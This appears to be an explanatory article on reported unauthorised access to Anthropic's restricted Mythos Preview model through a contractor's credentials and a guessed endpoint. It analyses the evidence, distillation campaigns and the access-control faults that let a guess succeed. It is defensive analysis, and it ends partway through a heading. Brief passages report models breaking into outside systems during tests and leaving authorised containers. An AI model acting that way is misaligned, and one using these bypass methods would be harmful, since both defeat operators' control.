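# Unauthorised access to a restricted AI model through a vendor's credentials and a guessed URL: how it happens and how to contain it

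## What is a restricted model, and what does access to it give?

A restricted model is an AI model that its developer runs but offers only to people or organisations it has chosen. Developers restrict a model when they think general release would be dangerous, or when they want a small group to try it first. For example, the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but kept it from the public because of the model's skill at breaking into software. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a small private group had been using it since launch day, apparently through a contractor's access and a guess at the model's web address (recounted in The Next Web, *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, 2026). The way people reach a model determines what such a group gets and what the developer can still take back.

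### The path of a request

Suppose a bank has permission to use a restricted model, and one of its security engineers wants to check some of the bank's code for flaws. A program on her laptop sends a message containing the code, an instruction, a model identifier and a credential. The message travels over an encrypted connection to an endpoint, the network address that receives requests for a model. The model identifier is the name of the model that should answer. A developer usually runs many models behind one service, and the identifier selects one of them. Depending on the service, it appears in the body of the message or in the web address. The credential in this case is a secret string of characters tied to the bank's account, but the term also covers passwords and the session tokens a browser keeps after a login.

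The request arrives at a gateway, the service that checks requests and passes them on. The gateway's first job is authentication, which means establishing who sent the request. It looks up the secret string and finds the bank's project. Most such strings are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, with no proof that the holder is the owner. So this check shows that the request carries the bank's key, but not that the bank sent it.

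The gateway then handles authorisation, which means deciding whether this account may do what the request asks. For an ordinary model, nearly every customer in good standing is authorised. A restricted model also requires an entitlement, which is a recorded permission for one person or project to use one named model. If the gateway finds no entitlement, it should refuse the request, even if the credential is valid. If it finds one, it counts the request against the account's limits, logs it and sends the text to the machines that run the model.

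The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, spread over processors in a data centre. It produces its answer in fragments of words called tokens, and the gateway sends the answer back and counts the tokens for billing. On a long task, the program on the laptop runs each test the model proposes, sends back the result and waits for the next proposal, perhaps hundreds of times. Each round is a new request, and a strict gateway checks every one afresh, which is the idea behind zero trust design. The engineer receives the model's text, but its weights are never sent to the laptop.

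In this arrangement, the credential and, above all, the entitlement protect a restricted model. The endpoint and the identifier are not secrets. Developers publish both in their documentation for ordinary models, and knowing them should not help anyone gain access to a restricted one.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic set out who would get such entitlements, and why, in *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of 7 April. It described Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model that could code well enough to outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. In the preceding weeks, the company wrote, the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that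 let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the fault. The model also chained several flaws in the Linux kernel to go from an ordinary user's rights to complete control of the machine.

The same skill helps people both patch software and attack it, and Anthropic planned to give the patchers a head start. It named eleven outside launch partners. Three run large cloud services (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), four make devices, chips or network equipment (Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA), and two sell security products (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks). The others were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to other organisations that build or maintain critical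 software. It put their number at "over 40", while The Next Web reported "around 40". Either count, added to the eleven launch partners, fits the "roughly 50 initial partners" that Anthropic mentioned in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), when it added about 150 more organisations on 2 June.

Partners could reach the model through Anthropic's own programming interface, the Claude API, or through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry. Each cloud service has its own accounts and permissions, so the list of permitted customers had to be enforced in several places. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and set the price afterwards at $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it produced. It calls the arrangement a "gated research preview" on its product page, *Claude Project Glasswing*.

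Anthropic said in the announcement that it hoped eventually to offer models of this class at scale, but first had to make progress on safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new safeguards on a coming, less risky model. In April 2026, Anthropic was therefore limiting who could use Mythos Preview in place of safeguards it did not yet consider good enough for a public release. Anyone who got round that limit also bypassed much of what made the release acceptable to Anthropic. By 6 October, Anthropic had moved to an expanded scheme with three tiers of access, in which qualifying security professionals apply for the level that suits their work.

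### Use and theft

Access lets the bank's engineer use the model. She can question it for as long as her credential works, and so can anyone else who holds that credential or gets a request past the gateway another way. Bloomberg's report in April described this kind of use.

Stealing a model's weights (its parameters) is different from using the model without authorisation, and worse. A thief who copies the weights needs expensive hardware to run the model, but no credential or gateway. The developer cannot see or limit the thief's requests or cut off access, and the thief can retrain the copy to remove its refusals. If an intruder is only using the model without authorisation, the developer can revoke the credential, cap the number of requests and, if the logs are detailed enough to distinguish the intruder from the legitimate user of the same account, read what the intruder asked for.

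Revoking access only prevents further use of the model, though. If the model wrote a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) on Tuesday and the developer cancels the key on Wednesday, the exploit still works until someone patches the flaw.

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's September threat report, shows how much an intruder can do in the meantime. Criminals whom Anthropic suspected of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole AI keys from one of their victims and used one of them for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain that they compromised. They did this without taking any model weights. The models in the report's cyber cases were ones that Anthropic sells generally.

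### Copying a model through its answers

Someone with access can also use the restricted model to train another model, which they can keep using after the access ends. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The simplest method is to send the stronger model many prompts, store the answers, and train the weaker model to produce similar answers to similar prompts. The stronger model can also grade the weaker model's work, with the grades used in training, or generate tasks for it to practise on. Laboratories routinely and legitimately do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

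In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract more than 16 million exchanges from Claude. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, which is valuable training material. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The accounts often came from commercial resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests.

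The volumes grew later in the year. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators it linked to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly three million a day from over 3,500 accounts, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). That peak is roughly 850 exchanges per account per day. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described a similar campaign against its own models in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. It said the operators had manipulated their exchanges with the models to draw out reasoning that OpenAI withholds from the final answer. They had not broken its encryption, compromised a database or accessed stored conversations, according to OpenAI.

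A distilled copy usually has only some of the original model's abilities. Anthropic worries that the copy acquires these without the safeguards, since a model trained on another's answers to coding problems is unlikely to learn its refusals as well. Like weight theft, distillation produces a model that the original developer cannot withdraw, though a weaker one.

These figures need some caution because they are the accuser's own attributions, and Anthropic used the February disclosure to argue for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it already favoured. How much a laboratory gains from copying is also unsettled, and is the main question of *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in the newsletter Interconnects. In October Anthropic reported early evidence, in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), that new defences had cut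 the data harvested by around 90 to 99%.

For a small group with one contractor's access, distillation looks like the lesser danger because it takes many requests. People typing questions by hand would not come near the volume of even the smallest of these campaigns, but a script might. At one request every ten seconds, it would pass 150,000 requests in about two and a half weeks, if nothing capped the rate and nobody noticed. The most capable models are not exempt. Anthropic's September report covers misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, and its only case involving a model of the Mythos class or its sibling class, Fable, was illicit distillation.

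### How dangerous was Mythos Preview?

The value of unauthorised access depends on what the model can do, and some evidence of that comes from outside Anthropic. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Mythos Preview in April 2026. In the first of two kinds of test, the model had to break into a single prepared system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the hardest of these tests, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

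The second kind is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to take over. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company's network and has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, and results were still improving at that limit. An attempt that used the whole budget would cost between $2,500 and $12,500 at the prices in the Glasswing announcement, depending on the mix of input and output tokens, and an intruder's use would be charged to another customer's account.

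In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model). This checkpoint finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. The earlier version had failed every attempt at "Cooling Tower", and no other model had finished it.

| Model | Month of AISI's report (2026) | "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" |
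|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | April | 3 of 10 | not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | May | 3 of 10 | not completed |

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research organisation Epoch AI, identifies the stronger checkpoint as the one that Glasswing participants received on 7 April. If this is correct, AISI's first and most quoted result understates the capabilities of the model the partners had, and presumably of the one the private group was using too.

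AISI noted that the test ranges had no active defenders and little defensive software, and that the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. The model also started with access to the network, which a real attacker has to obtain first. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

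When Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, the April version of Mythos Preview came out around seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out about three months ahead. A few of the scores come from Anthropic's own testing, but the large gains also appear on AISI's ranges and other outside benchmarks. Some people had suspected from the start that the alarm about Mythos Preview was partly marketing, since calling a product too dangerous to sell also advertises it. They had good evidence: GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, and its release brought no catastrophe. But Epoch found that some of the comparisons had used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others used tests so easy for both models that they could hardly show a difference.

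Those benchmarks mostly measure how well a model writes exploits for flaws that have already been identified. Sceptics have a stronger case when they doubt that Mythos Preview is better at finding flaws. Reports of serious vulnerabilities across 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic had just offered up to $100 million in credits to people searching for them. Older models with the same funding might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had already run several AI scanners over it, Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. This evidence seems to support Epoch's judgement that the model was a large advance in writing exploits but has not been shown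 to be one in finding flaws.

An intruder in April 2026 gained something ordinary customers could not buy, mainly the ability to turn a known weakness into a working attack quickly and with little expertise. The advantage was temporary. In June Anthropic released Mythos 5, which succeeded in 36.7% of runs on CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of complete attacks, against 29.2% for Mythos Preview. By October the company was offering Mythos 5.1 to security professionals who pass its verification.

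## What is known about the access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026?

Almost all public information about this case comes from one Bloomberg report and one short statement from Anthropic. Other outlets mostly repeated these, and some changed details, so it matters who first made each claim.

### From the announcement to the report

Fortune revealed the existence of Mythos Preview before Anthropic announced it, after a security lapse left details of the model in a publicly accessible database (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, 2026). Anthropic announced the model and Project Glasswing on 7 April. In the model's system card, which reports the developer's tests, Anthropic said it had decided against general release because of the large increase in capabilities.

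A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the model that same day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). They had been using it regularly by the time the report appeared two weeks later, at 9:41 pm UTC on 21 April.

Most of the known detail is in a long passage of the report that Slashdot, a technology news site, quoted under the same headline. The forum was a private Discord channel whose members hunt for information about unreleased models. They run bots that search unsecured websites, such as the code-sharing site GitHub, for details that Anthropic and other developers have posted. One member worked for an outside contractor of Anthropic's and had permission to use Anthropic models and the software for evaluating them. This person got the permission from a company for which they had done contract evaluation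 work on the models.

The group reached Mythos Preview by making "an educated guess about the model's online location", based on the format Anthropic had used for other models. A data breach at Mercor, a start-up that works with several AI developers on training, had revealed details of that format. The group also used search tools that are common among security researchers. The source told Bloomberg that the members wanted to play with new models, not to do damage, and that they had asked Mythos Preview for things like simple websites and sent it no cybersecurity prompts. The source added that the group could also use several other unreleased Anthropic models.

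Anthropic gave Bloomberg a short statement, then repeated it to other news organisations on 22 April. On 23 April Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing Bloomberg, wrote that the group still had access. Fortune had asked Anthropic for comment but received no immediate reply.

### How good is Bloomberg's evidence?

Bloomberg relied on one person, who asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal, and on documentation its reporters had viewed. The evidence included screenshots and a live demonstration of the model (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

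Bloomberg introduced this person only as someone familiar with the matter. In the passage on Slashdot, however, "the person" giving the account is also the one with the contractor's access. Gizmodo read it the same way and described the source as a member of the group. So the main witness was probably the worker whose permissions made the access possible. That worker is well placed to know how the group got in, but also has strong reasons to make it sound harmless, since they could lose their work and perhaps face legal trouble.

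The live demonstration is better evidence than the screenshots, which anyone can forge. If the model shown was Mythos Preview, someone outside the approved organisations was able to send it requests shortly before 21 April. A viewer would need some way to tell it from another Claude model, because a name on a screen is weak evidence. No demonstration could show when the group first gained access, how it did so, how many people used the model or what they had asked it in the previous two weeks. Screenshots with reliable dates might help establish when the access began.

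The claim that the group's prompts were harmless has the least support, because one member can hardly vouch for what all the others typed, and only someone with the logs could check. The source told Bloomberg that the group built simple websites both because it had no interest in doing damage and because it was trying to avoid detection by Anthropic. The second reason makes the claim more believable in one way, since a group that wants to keep its access has a motive to avoid prompts that might trigger an alarm. But it also means the members knew they should not have access and had thought about what Anthropic might look for.

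The table below gives the source for each of the main claims and what supports it.

| Claim | Who made it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release | Anthropic | Its own announcement and system card |
| Anthropic opened an investigation | Anthropic | Its statement to several news organisations |
| People without authorisation could use the model around 21 April | Bloomberg's source | Screenshots and a live demonstration for Bloomberg |
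| Access began on 7 April and use was regular | Bloomberg's source | Mainly the source's word |
| A contractor's permission and a guessed location opened the way | Bloomberg's source | Mainly the source's word, probably first-hand |
| Clues to the location came from the Mercor breach | Bloomberg's source | The source's word |
| The group sent no cybersecurity prompts | Bloomberg's source | The word of someone with a motive to play it down |
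| The group could use other unreleased models | Bloomberg's source | The source's word |
| Nothing beyond the vendor environment was affected | Anthropic | An early finding, with no evidence published |

Some rows marked as the source's word may rest on more evidence than that, since Bloomberg viewed documentation. Outsiders cannot tell which parts of the story the documentation covered.

The number of outlets that carried the story adds little to the evidence, because articles that repeat Bloomberg's report all count as one source. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) is typical. It credits Bloomberg in its headline and repeats Bloomberg's account of the same-day access and the regular use.

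### What Anthropic said

Anthropic told reporters it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" to Mythos Preview through one of its third-party vendor environments. A vendor environment is the accounts, tools and networks that an outside contractor's staff use when working for the developer. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*, which drew on the news agency AFP, reports that Anthropic uses a small number of vendors to help with model development. This fits the source's description of contract work evaluating Anthropic's models.

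In this statement, Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating, but not that anyone had gained access. Its mention of a vendor environment may not be independent evidence for the reported route. Bloomberg had presumably put the story to Anthropic before publishing, and Anthropic may only have been describing the claim it had received.

Anthropic did not deny the access either. It could presumably find out fairly quickly which accounts had sent requests to Mythos Preview. If the logs had shown only approved accounts, it would have had good reason to say so while newspapers around the world were reporting a breach of its most dangerous model. The lack of a denial is only weak evidence that Bloomberg's report was right in substance, because companies tend to say little on the first day of an inquiry whatever they have found.

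Anthropic also said it had no evidence of effects outside the vendor environment. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, citing an email from a company spokesperson, said Anthropic had not yet detected any breach outside that environment or any compromise of its own systems. This was the position on 22 April, one day after the report, and Anthropic may later have found more or confirmed that there was nothing to find.

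Some outlets misreported Anthropic's statement. Futurism wrote that Anthropic had found no evidence of unauthorised access to Mythos at all, which would have contradicted Bloomberg. CBS News, SiliconANGLE and The Next Web all reported that Anthropic had no evidence of anything beyond the vendor environment, and Futurism probably dropped that qualifier when paraphrasing. Particle News' *Anthropic Probes Unauthorized Access to Mythos During Restricted Trial*, an automated summary of AFP's coverage, erred in the other direction. It said Anthropic was investigating "unauthorized access", without mentioning that the access was a claim made in a report. It also described the vendor environment as separate from the systems that serve paying customers, which is plausible but needs a better source than an automated summary.

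Even if Anthropic's finding held up completely, it would give only limited comfort. It would mean that the intruders had not moved into the company's internal network, where they might have reached source code, customer data or the model's weights. No outlet has alleged theft of the weights, and an analysis from The Verge, reproduced in Techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation* (2026), contrasted the case with wholesale theft of the model. But Anthropic was restricting *use* of Mythos Preview, and if the group could send it requests from inside a vendor environment, it already had that use and did not need to go further. The same goes for the other unreleased models, though Anthropic's reported statement covered only Mythos Preview and so neither confirmed nor denied access to them.

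### Where the accounts conflict

The accounts differ most over the contractor's role. According to the passage on Slashdot, the worker had permission to use Anthropic models through contract work. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reported that the group used the access credentials of this worker, who was one of its members. *A Contractor’s Keys Unlocked Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Preview* (2026), from the security company PointGuard AI, called the credentials "compromised". Rankiteo's *Anthropic and Microsoft* (2026), an automated summary, reported that the group exploited shared contractor accounts and API keys. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, the worker got in first and then gave colleagues access.

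These would be different events. Security people usually call a credential compromised when an outsider has obtained it against the owner's wishes, but Bloomberg's source describes an owner who took part. If accounts were shared, several of the vendor's staff would have used one login, and the logs might not show who did what. "Colleagues" suggests other employees of the contractor, but Bloomberg described members of a Discord channel. The passage on Slashdot does not mention credential theft, shared accounts, API keys or colleagues. It is safer to treat these details as guesses or loose paraphrase until someone produces a source for them.

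The Decoder's version is the most reasonable of the additions, since the other members must have reached the model somehow. They could have used the worker's credentials, sent their prompts to the worker to type in, or found a URL that didn't require authentication. Bloomberg's source described a mix of tactics, which is consistent with all three.

The reports differ slightly on whether the person still worked for the contractor. The Next Web and VKTR, a publication about AI at work, described the person as currently employed there. The passage on Slashdot uses the present tense for the permission ("has permission") but the perfect for the contract work ("have performed"), so the person may still have been doing that work, or may have finished it and kept the access. If the work was over, somebody forgot to close an account, which is a more ordinary mistake than giving a current worker too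 much access.

The vendor was probably a company other than Mercor, though readers could easily confuse the two because Bloomberg mentioned both in the same few sentences. Bloomberg named Mercor as the place where details of Anthropic's format had leaked, but for security reasons it refused to name the company that had given the worker permission. It is unlikely to have printed that company's name a sentence or two earlier if it was trying to protect it.

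Accounts of the guess also vary. Bloomberg used the phrase "online location", which The Next Web and Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026) took to mean a web address (URL). eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* wrote that the group had worked out where the model was hosted from patterns in earlier deployments, and Tom's Hardware mentioned Anthropic's file systems and naming formats. A guessed web address is the better-supported reading. None of these outlets reported another version, in which the group kept an address it already knew and changed only the model identifier. Bloomberg's wording does not suggest that version but does not quite rule it out, because a service may put the identifier inside the web address, in which case guessing the name also means guessing the location.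 Deciding between the two would require seeing the address, which nobody has published.

VKTR also reports that the group tried several strategies before one succeeded. Bloomberg's phrase "mix of tactics" could equally mean that the group combined them. The difference would matter to an investigator because failed attempts often leave traces in the logs and would have given Anthropic or the vendor a chance to notice on the first day.

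None of these reports describes anyone posing as an Anthropic employee, a Glasswing partner or another contractor, so they don't support calling the case impersonation, as some retellings do. In Bloomberg's account, the worker used their own permission. If other members used the worker's login, the system would have recorded them as the worker. An engineer might loosely call that impersonation, even though the worker would have helped, but no one has established that it happened.

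Dashboard screenshots that circulated online as proof of the access are also unverified. Bloomberg's reporters saw screenshots from their source, but no outlet named here has matched those to the ones posted online.

David Lindner, chief information security officer (CISO) of Contrast Security, told Fortune that the leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access to the model. He also said that if a random Discord forum could get in, China already had. He offered no evidence about China, and his explanation does not match the reported route, which ran through a contractor that evaluated models for Anthropic, not through one of the approved companies. He may well be right about his general point that it is hard to keep a secret among so many people. PointGuard AI, however, treated his speculation as evidence about the case, listing it as an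 "explicit nation-state exposure assessment from a credible CISO" and counting it among the reasons to rate the incident as more serious.

### What nobody has disclosed

Neither Anthropic nor Bloomberg has named the vendor, in Bloomberg's case deliberately. The endpoint has not been published either. That is reasonable while the weakness might still be open, but outsiders cannot tell whether the guessed URL led to a public address, an address that only the vendor's network could reach, or an evaluation tool connected to Mythos Preview.

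Less is known about the controls. Anthropic has not explained whether the worker's permission covered Mythos Preview. The address had to be guessed, which suggests that nobody had given it to the worker and therefore that the model was not part of the assigned work. This does not show that any system was set up to refuse the request. One Slashdot reader suggested that Anthropic had tied the model to a general preview group also used for other purposes, and had relied on members not to go looking for it. This would explain the facts, including the access to other unreleased models, but it is an outsider's speculation.

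Nobody has published the volume of use, and "regularly" might mean a few prompts an evening or a script that ran all day. Bloomberg wrote of a handful of people but did not make clear whether all of them sent requests or some only watched.

There is no public end date for the access. The last report on this is Fortune's of 23 April, which relied on Bloomberg and so may describe the situation two days earlier. Anthropic has probably closed the route since, because it knew which kind of environment to check and the source had shown the model to reporters, but there is no known public statement from Anthropic confirming this. According to the source, the access ran from 7 April to about 21 April, and it may have continued after that.

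### What became of the investigation?

No published outcome of Anthropic's investigation is known. devtake's *A Discord group guessed Anthropic's URL pattern and walked into Claude Mythos* (2026) reports in an update of 29 April that Anthropic had publicly confirmed the access, but it mistakes confirmation of an investigation for confirmation of the access itself. Among the articles it cites as support, the one by CBS News reported only that Anthropic had confirmed an investigation into a *possible* breach, and the headline of another quotes Anthropic as saying "We're investigating".

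Later in the year, public discussion of Anthropic's security shifted to a different set of incidents. On 30 July the company disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. These incidents are easy to confuse with the unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview because the earliest of them also dates from April 2026.

On 10 August, 22 members of the US House of Representatives wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, with 17 numbered questions about the tests. The letter, published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), does not mention the Discord group. Some of the questions are broad, such as those about other incidents in which a model affected outside companies and about every time in the past year that an internally deployed model had gone outside its authorised container. But even these concern what models did, so Anthropic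 could have answered them in full without mentioning anyone's unauthorised use of a model.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, attributes the test incidents partly to a failure of operational security, lists changes the company had made over the previous month and announces plans for an independent review with METR, an organisation that tests AI models. No comparable account of the April access has come to light, nor has any outside review of it.

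Anthropic could also have disclosed the case in its October filing for a stock market listing, since companies that sell shares to the public must tell investors about serious risks. Nearly a third of the filing's 335 pages cover risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic warned there in general terms that hackers or insiders could gain unauthorised access to information about its models, and that someone might take a job under a false identity to do so. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) highlighted two specific disclosures. Four models had reached outside systems during tests, and Anthropic had held up the training of a new model for more than a month to improve its protection against theft of weights and other intellectual property. Neither disclosure describes the April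 access, and the newspaper did not connect the delay to it.

The filing, or one of Anthropic's later system cards or risk reports, may still contain a sentence about the case. Anthropic may also have finished its inquiry and told only the vendor and the Glasswing partners.

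## Why can a guessed address open a restricted model?

According to Bloomberg, the Discord group reached Mythos Preview partly by working out its address. On a well-built service, the address alone would not have let them in, because the gateway refuses any request without an entitlement to the model. On the web, the refusal is usually a 403 ("forbidden") or a 404 ("not found"). A 404 has the advantage that it doesn't confirm that the model exists.

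Kyars (2026) makes the same argument in *Mythos*, a blog post from the week of the report. He writes that plenty of internal names are guessable, and that the failure was that the contractor's existing access seems to have worked on the model once the contractor knew its address. Kyars inferred this from press coverage alone. Still, if the contractor was not entitled to use Mythos Preview, something was wrong with the authorisation.

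### What engineers call this fault

MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, has listed this fault since 2006. Its entry, *CWE-425*, defines "direct request", better known as forced browsing, as a web application's failure to enforce authorisation on all its restricted addresses, scripts or files. This typically happens because developers assume that people can reach a page only by following links to it. They check permissions at some points along that path, so anyone who types in the final address skips the checks. One of MITRE's examples is a document-sharing tool that stopped people from listing hidden folders but still served the files in them to anyone who requested them directly.

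*Broken Access Control*, by StackHawk, which sells security testing, gives a typical example. A website hides the link to its administrators' reports from ordinary users, but the page still loads for those who have logged in, because the server authenticates them without checking whether they are authorised to see it.

OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security, has two more terms for flaws in the programming interfaces (APIs) through which programs exchange data. It published its first list of the top ten API risks in 2019 and a new edition in 2023, according to ISACA's *Reviewing the 2023 OWASP API Top 10*. The first risk on the 2023 list is broken object-level authorisation, which lets a user who is allowed to use a function apply it to something that belongs to someone else. StackHawk gives the example of a customer who changes the number in a request for her own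 invoice and receives a stranger's.

Broken function-level authorisation, fifth on the list, means that a user can call a function they should not have access to. *OWASP API*, a set of notes that appears to reproduce OWASP's text, distinguishes it from broken object-level authorisation by whether the user was meant to have access to the function. *Broken Function Level Authorization*, a similar set of notes, suggests testing whether someone in one group can use a function meant only for another group by guessing its address, which is close to what happened in the Mythos case.

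A restricted model can have either fault. If all of a developer's models share one address and each request specifies a model, the model is the object, and the missing check is at object level. If each model has its own address, the fault looks more like forced browsing or a function-level failure. Engineers can use this distinction to work out where the check is missing. A check on the address alone would catch the second fault but miss the first, because every customer has good reason to use the shared address.

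Object-level checks are also easy to leave out. Developers often describe an API in a standard machine-readable format before they build it, but *OpenAPI Specification Extended Security Scheme* (2022) points out that such formats had no properly defined way to describe objects or who may use them. Programmers then have to add the rule about who may use which model when they write the code, and reviewers who read only the API's description will not see if it is missing.

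### Four designs in which a guess works

Suppose a developer has a public model, Heron, and a restricted one, Osprey. Dana works for a contractor that evaluates Heron. She doesn't have permission to use Osprey, but she guesses its name and sends it a request. She could get an answer in at least four ways.

**The permission covers every model.** When the developer set up Dana's account, its system had only one permission, "may use models". The gateway checks that Dana has this permission but not which model she is requesting. This did no harm while every model was public. It became a security hole when the developer put Osprey behind the same gateway, even though nobody had changed the code or Dana's account.

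With **a wildcard rule**, the gateway checks the model's name against a pattern, such as "any model whose name begins with *eval*". An engineer wrote the rule so that contractors would not have to wait for approval to use each new test version. Osprey's team then followed the usual naming convention, so the rule let Dana in automatically. OWASP's *Authorization Cheat Sheet* recommends denying access by default whenever an application exposes something new, and being able to justify each permission explicitly. A wildcard instead grants access to models that did not exist when somebody approved the rule.

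The web page Dana uses shows only the models meant for her, but the service behind the page answers requests for any model. Its designers relied on the menu to restrict access. *API 05:2023 — Broken function level authorization* describes the general form of this mistake, in which an API depends on the user's program to call only the functions that suit the user's role. The user controls that program and can replace it with another.

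In a proxy design, Dana sends her requests to an evaluation tool, which forwards them to the developer's gateway under its own key. That key opens every model because the tool has to test them all. The gateway receives a valid key that is entitled to use Osprey, so it is correct to answer, given the information it has. The error is in the tool, which passes on whatever model name Dana types without checking whether she is allowed to use that model.

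Engineers call this last fault the confused deputy problem. A program has more authority than its user and uses that authority to carry out the user's request. In the standard example, a compiler (a program that turns source code into runnable software) has permission to write to a company's billing file. A user without that permission asks the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrites the bills. Similarly, a developer could keep a flawless list of entitlements at its gateway and still serve Osprey to Dana, because the requests that reach the gateway don't identify her.

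Real systems can combine these designs. For example, an incomplete menu would explain why Dana had to guess the address, but her request could succeed only if there was also an overly broad permission, a proxy or no check at all.

### Which design fits the Mythos case?

All four possibilities are compatible with the public record. The worker reportedly had permission to use Anthropic "models", in the plural, which is consistent with an account-wide permission or a wildcard. The worker's evaluation software may have been a proxy like the one Dana used, which would also fit Anthropic's mention of a vendor environment. The need to guess the address suggests that Mythos Preview did not appear on any menu the worker could see.

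The source claims that the group could also use several other unreleased models, which is perhaps the most useful clue. If this is true, a single wrong setting on Mythos Preview probably doesn't explain the access. A broad permission or a shared powerful key would account for all the models. But the claim doesn't show whether the cause was an account-wide permission, a wildcard or a proxy.

Shane Fry, chief technology officer of RunSafe Security, gave eSecurity Planet a more specific explanation, saying that the users got in "reportedly by just changing a model name". That would point to an object-level fault, but Fry gives no source in the quoted remark, and the rest of the article gives a different account.

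Two other explanations do not require the contractor's permissions to have been too broad. The address may have required no authentication, but then the group would not have needed the contractor's access, which the source described as part of the method. Or the contractor's account may have been properly entitled to use Mythos Preview, perhaps because the vendor was due to evaluate it. The gateway would then have been right to give the contractor access, and the failure would have been that other people used that access too. This is less likely because the group guessed the address, but the contractor might not have known about the entitlement.

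The record of the first successful request should show which account or key was used, and the settings from that day should show which permission allowed it. Neither Anthropic nor the vendor has published the record or the settings.

### How long does guessing take?

Suppose the developer of Heron and Osprey builds every model name from three parts: one of 20 family names, one of 4 stage labels (such as "preview" or "test") and one of 3 ways of writing the version. The number of possible names is

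20 × 4 × 3 = 240.

At one attempt a second, a script tries all 240 candidate addresses in 4 minutes and finds the right one after about 2 minutes on average. Limiting Dana to one attempt a minute would extend the full search to only 4 hours.

Learning the naming scheme is harder, because someone who does not know how the parts fit together faces far more than 240 combinations. A leak about naming formats, such as the one Bloomberg's source attributed to the Mercor breach, therefore helps an attacker even if it contains no passwords. Once the developer publicly announces that its new model is called Osprey, an attacker who knows the scheme has only 4 × 3 = 12 candidates left to try.

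These numbers are invented, but they make it plausible that a group which already knew the format could find the model on the day it was announced.

A developer can make guessing impractical by choosing names at random. A random 128-bit name is a string of 128 binary digits, usually written as 32 letters and numerals. There are 2^128 possible names, or about 3.4 × 10^38. At a billion attempts a second, guessing a particular name would take about 5 × 10^21 years on average, several hundred billion times the age of the universe.

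### Why random names are not enough

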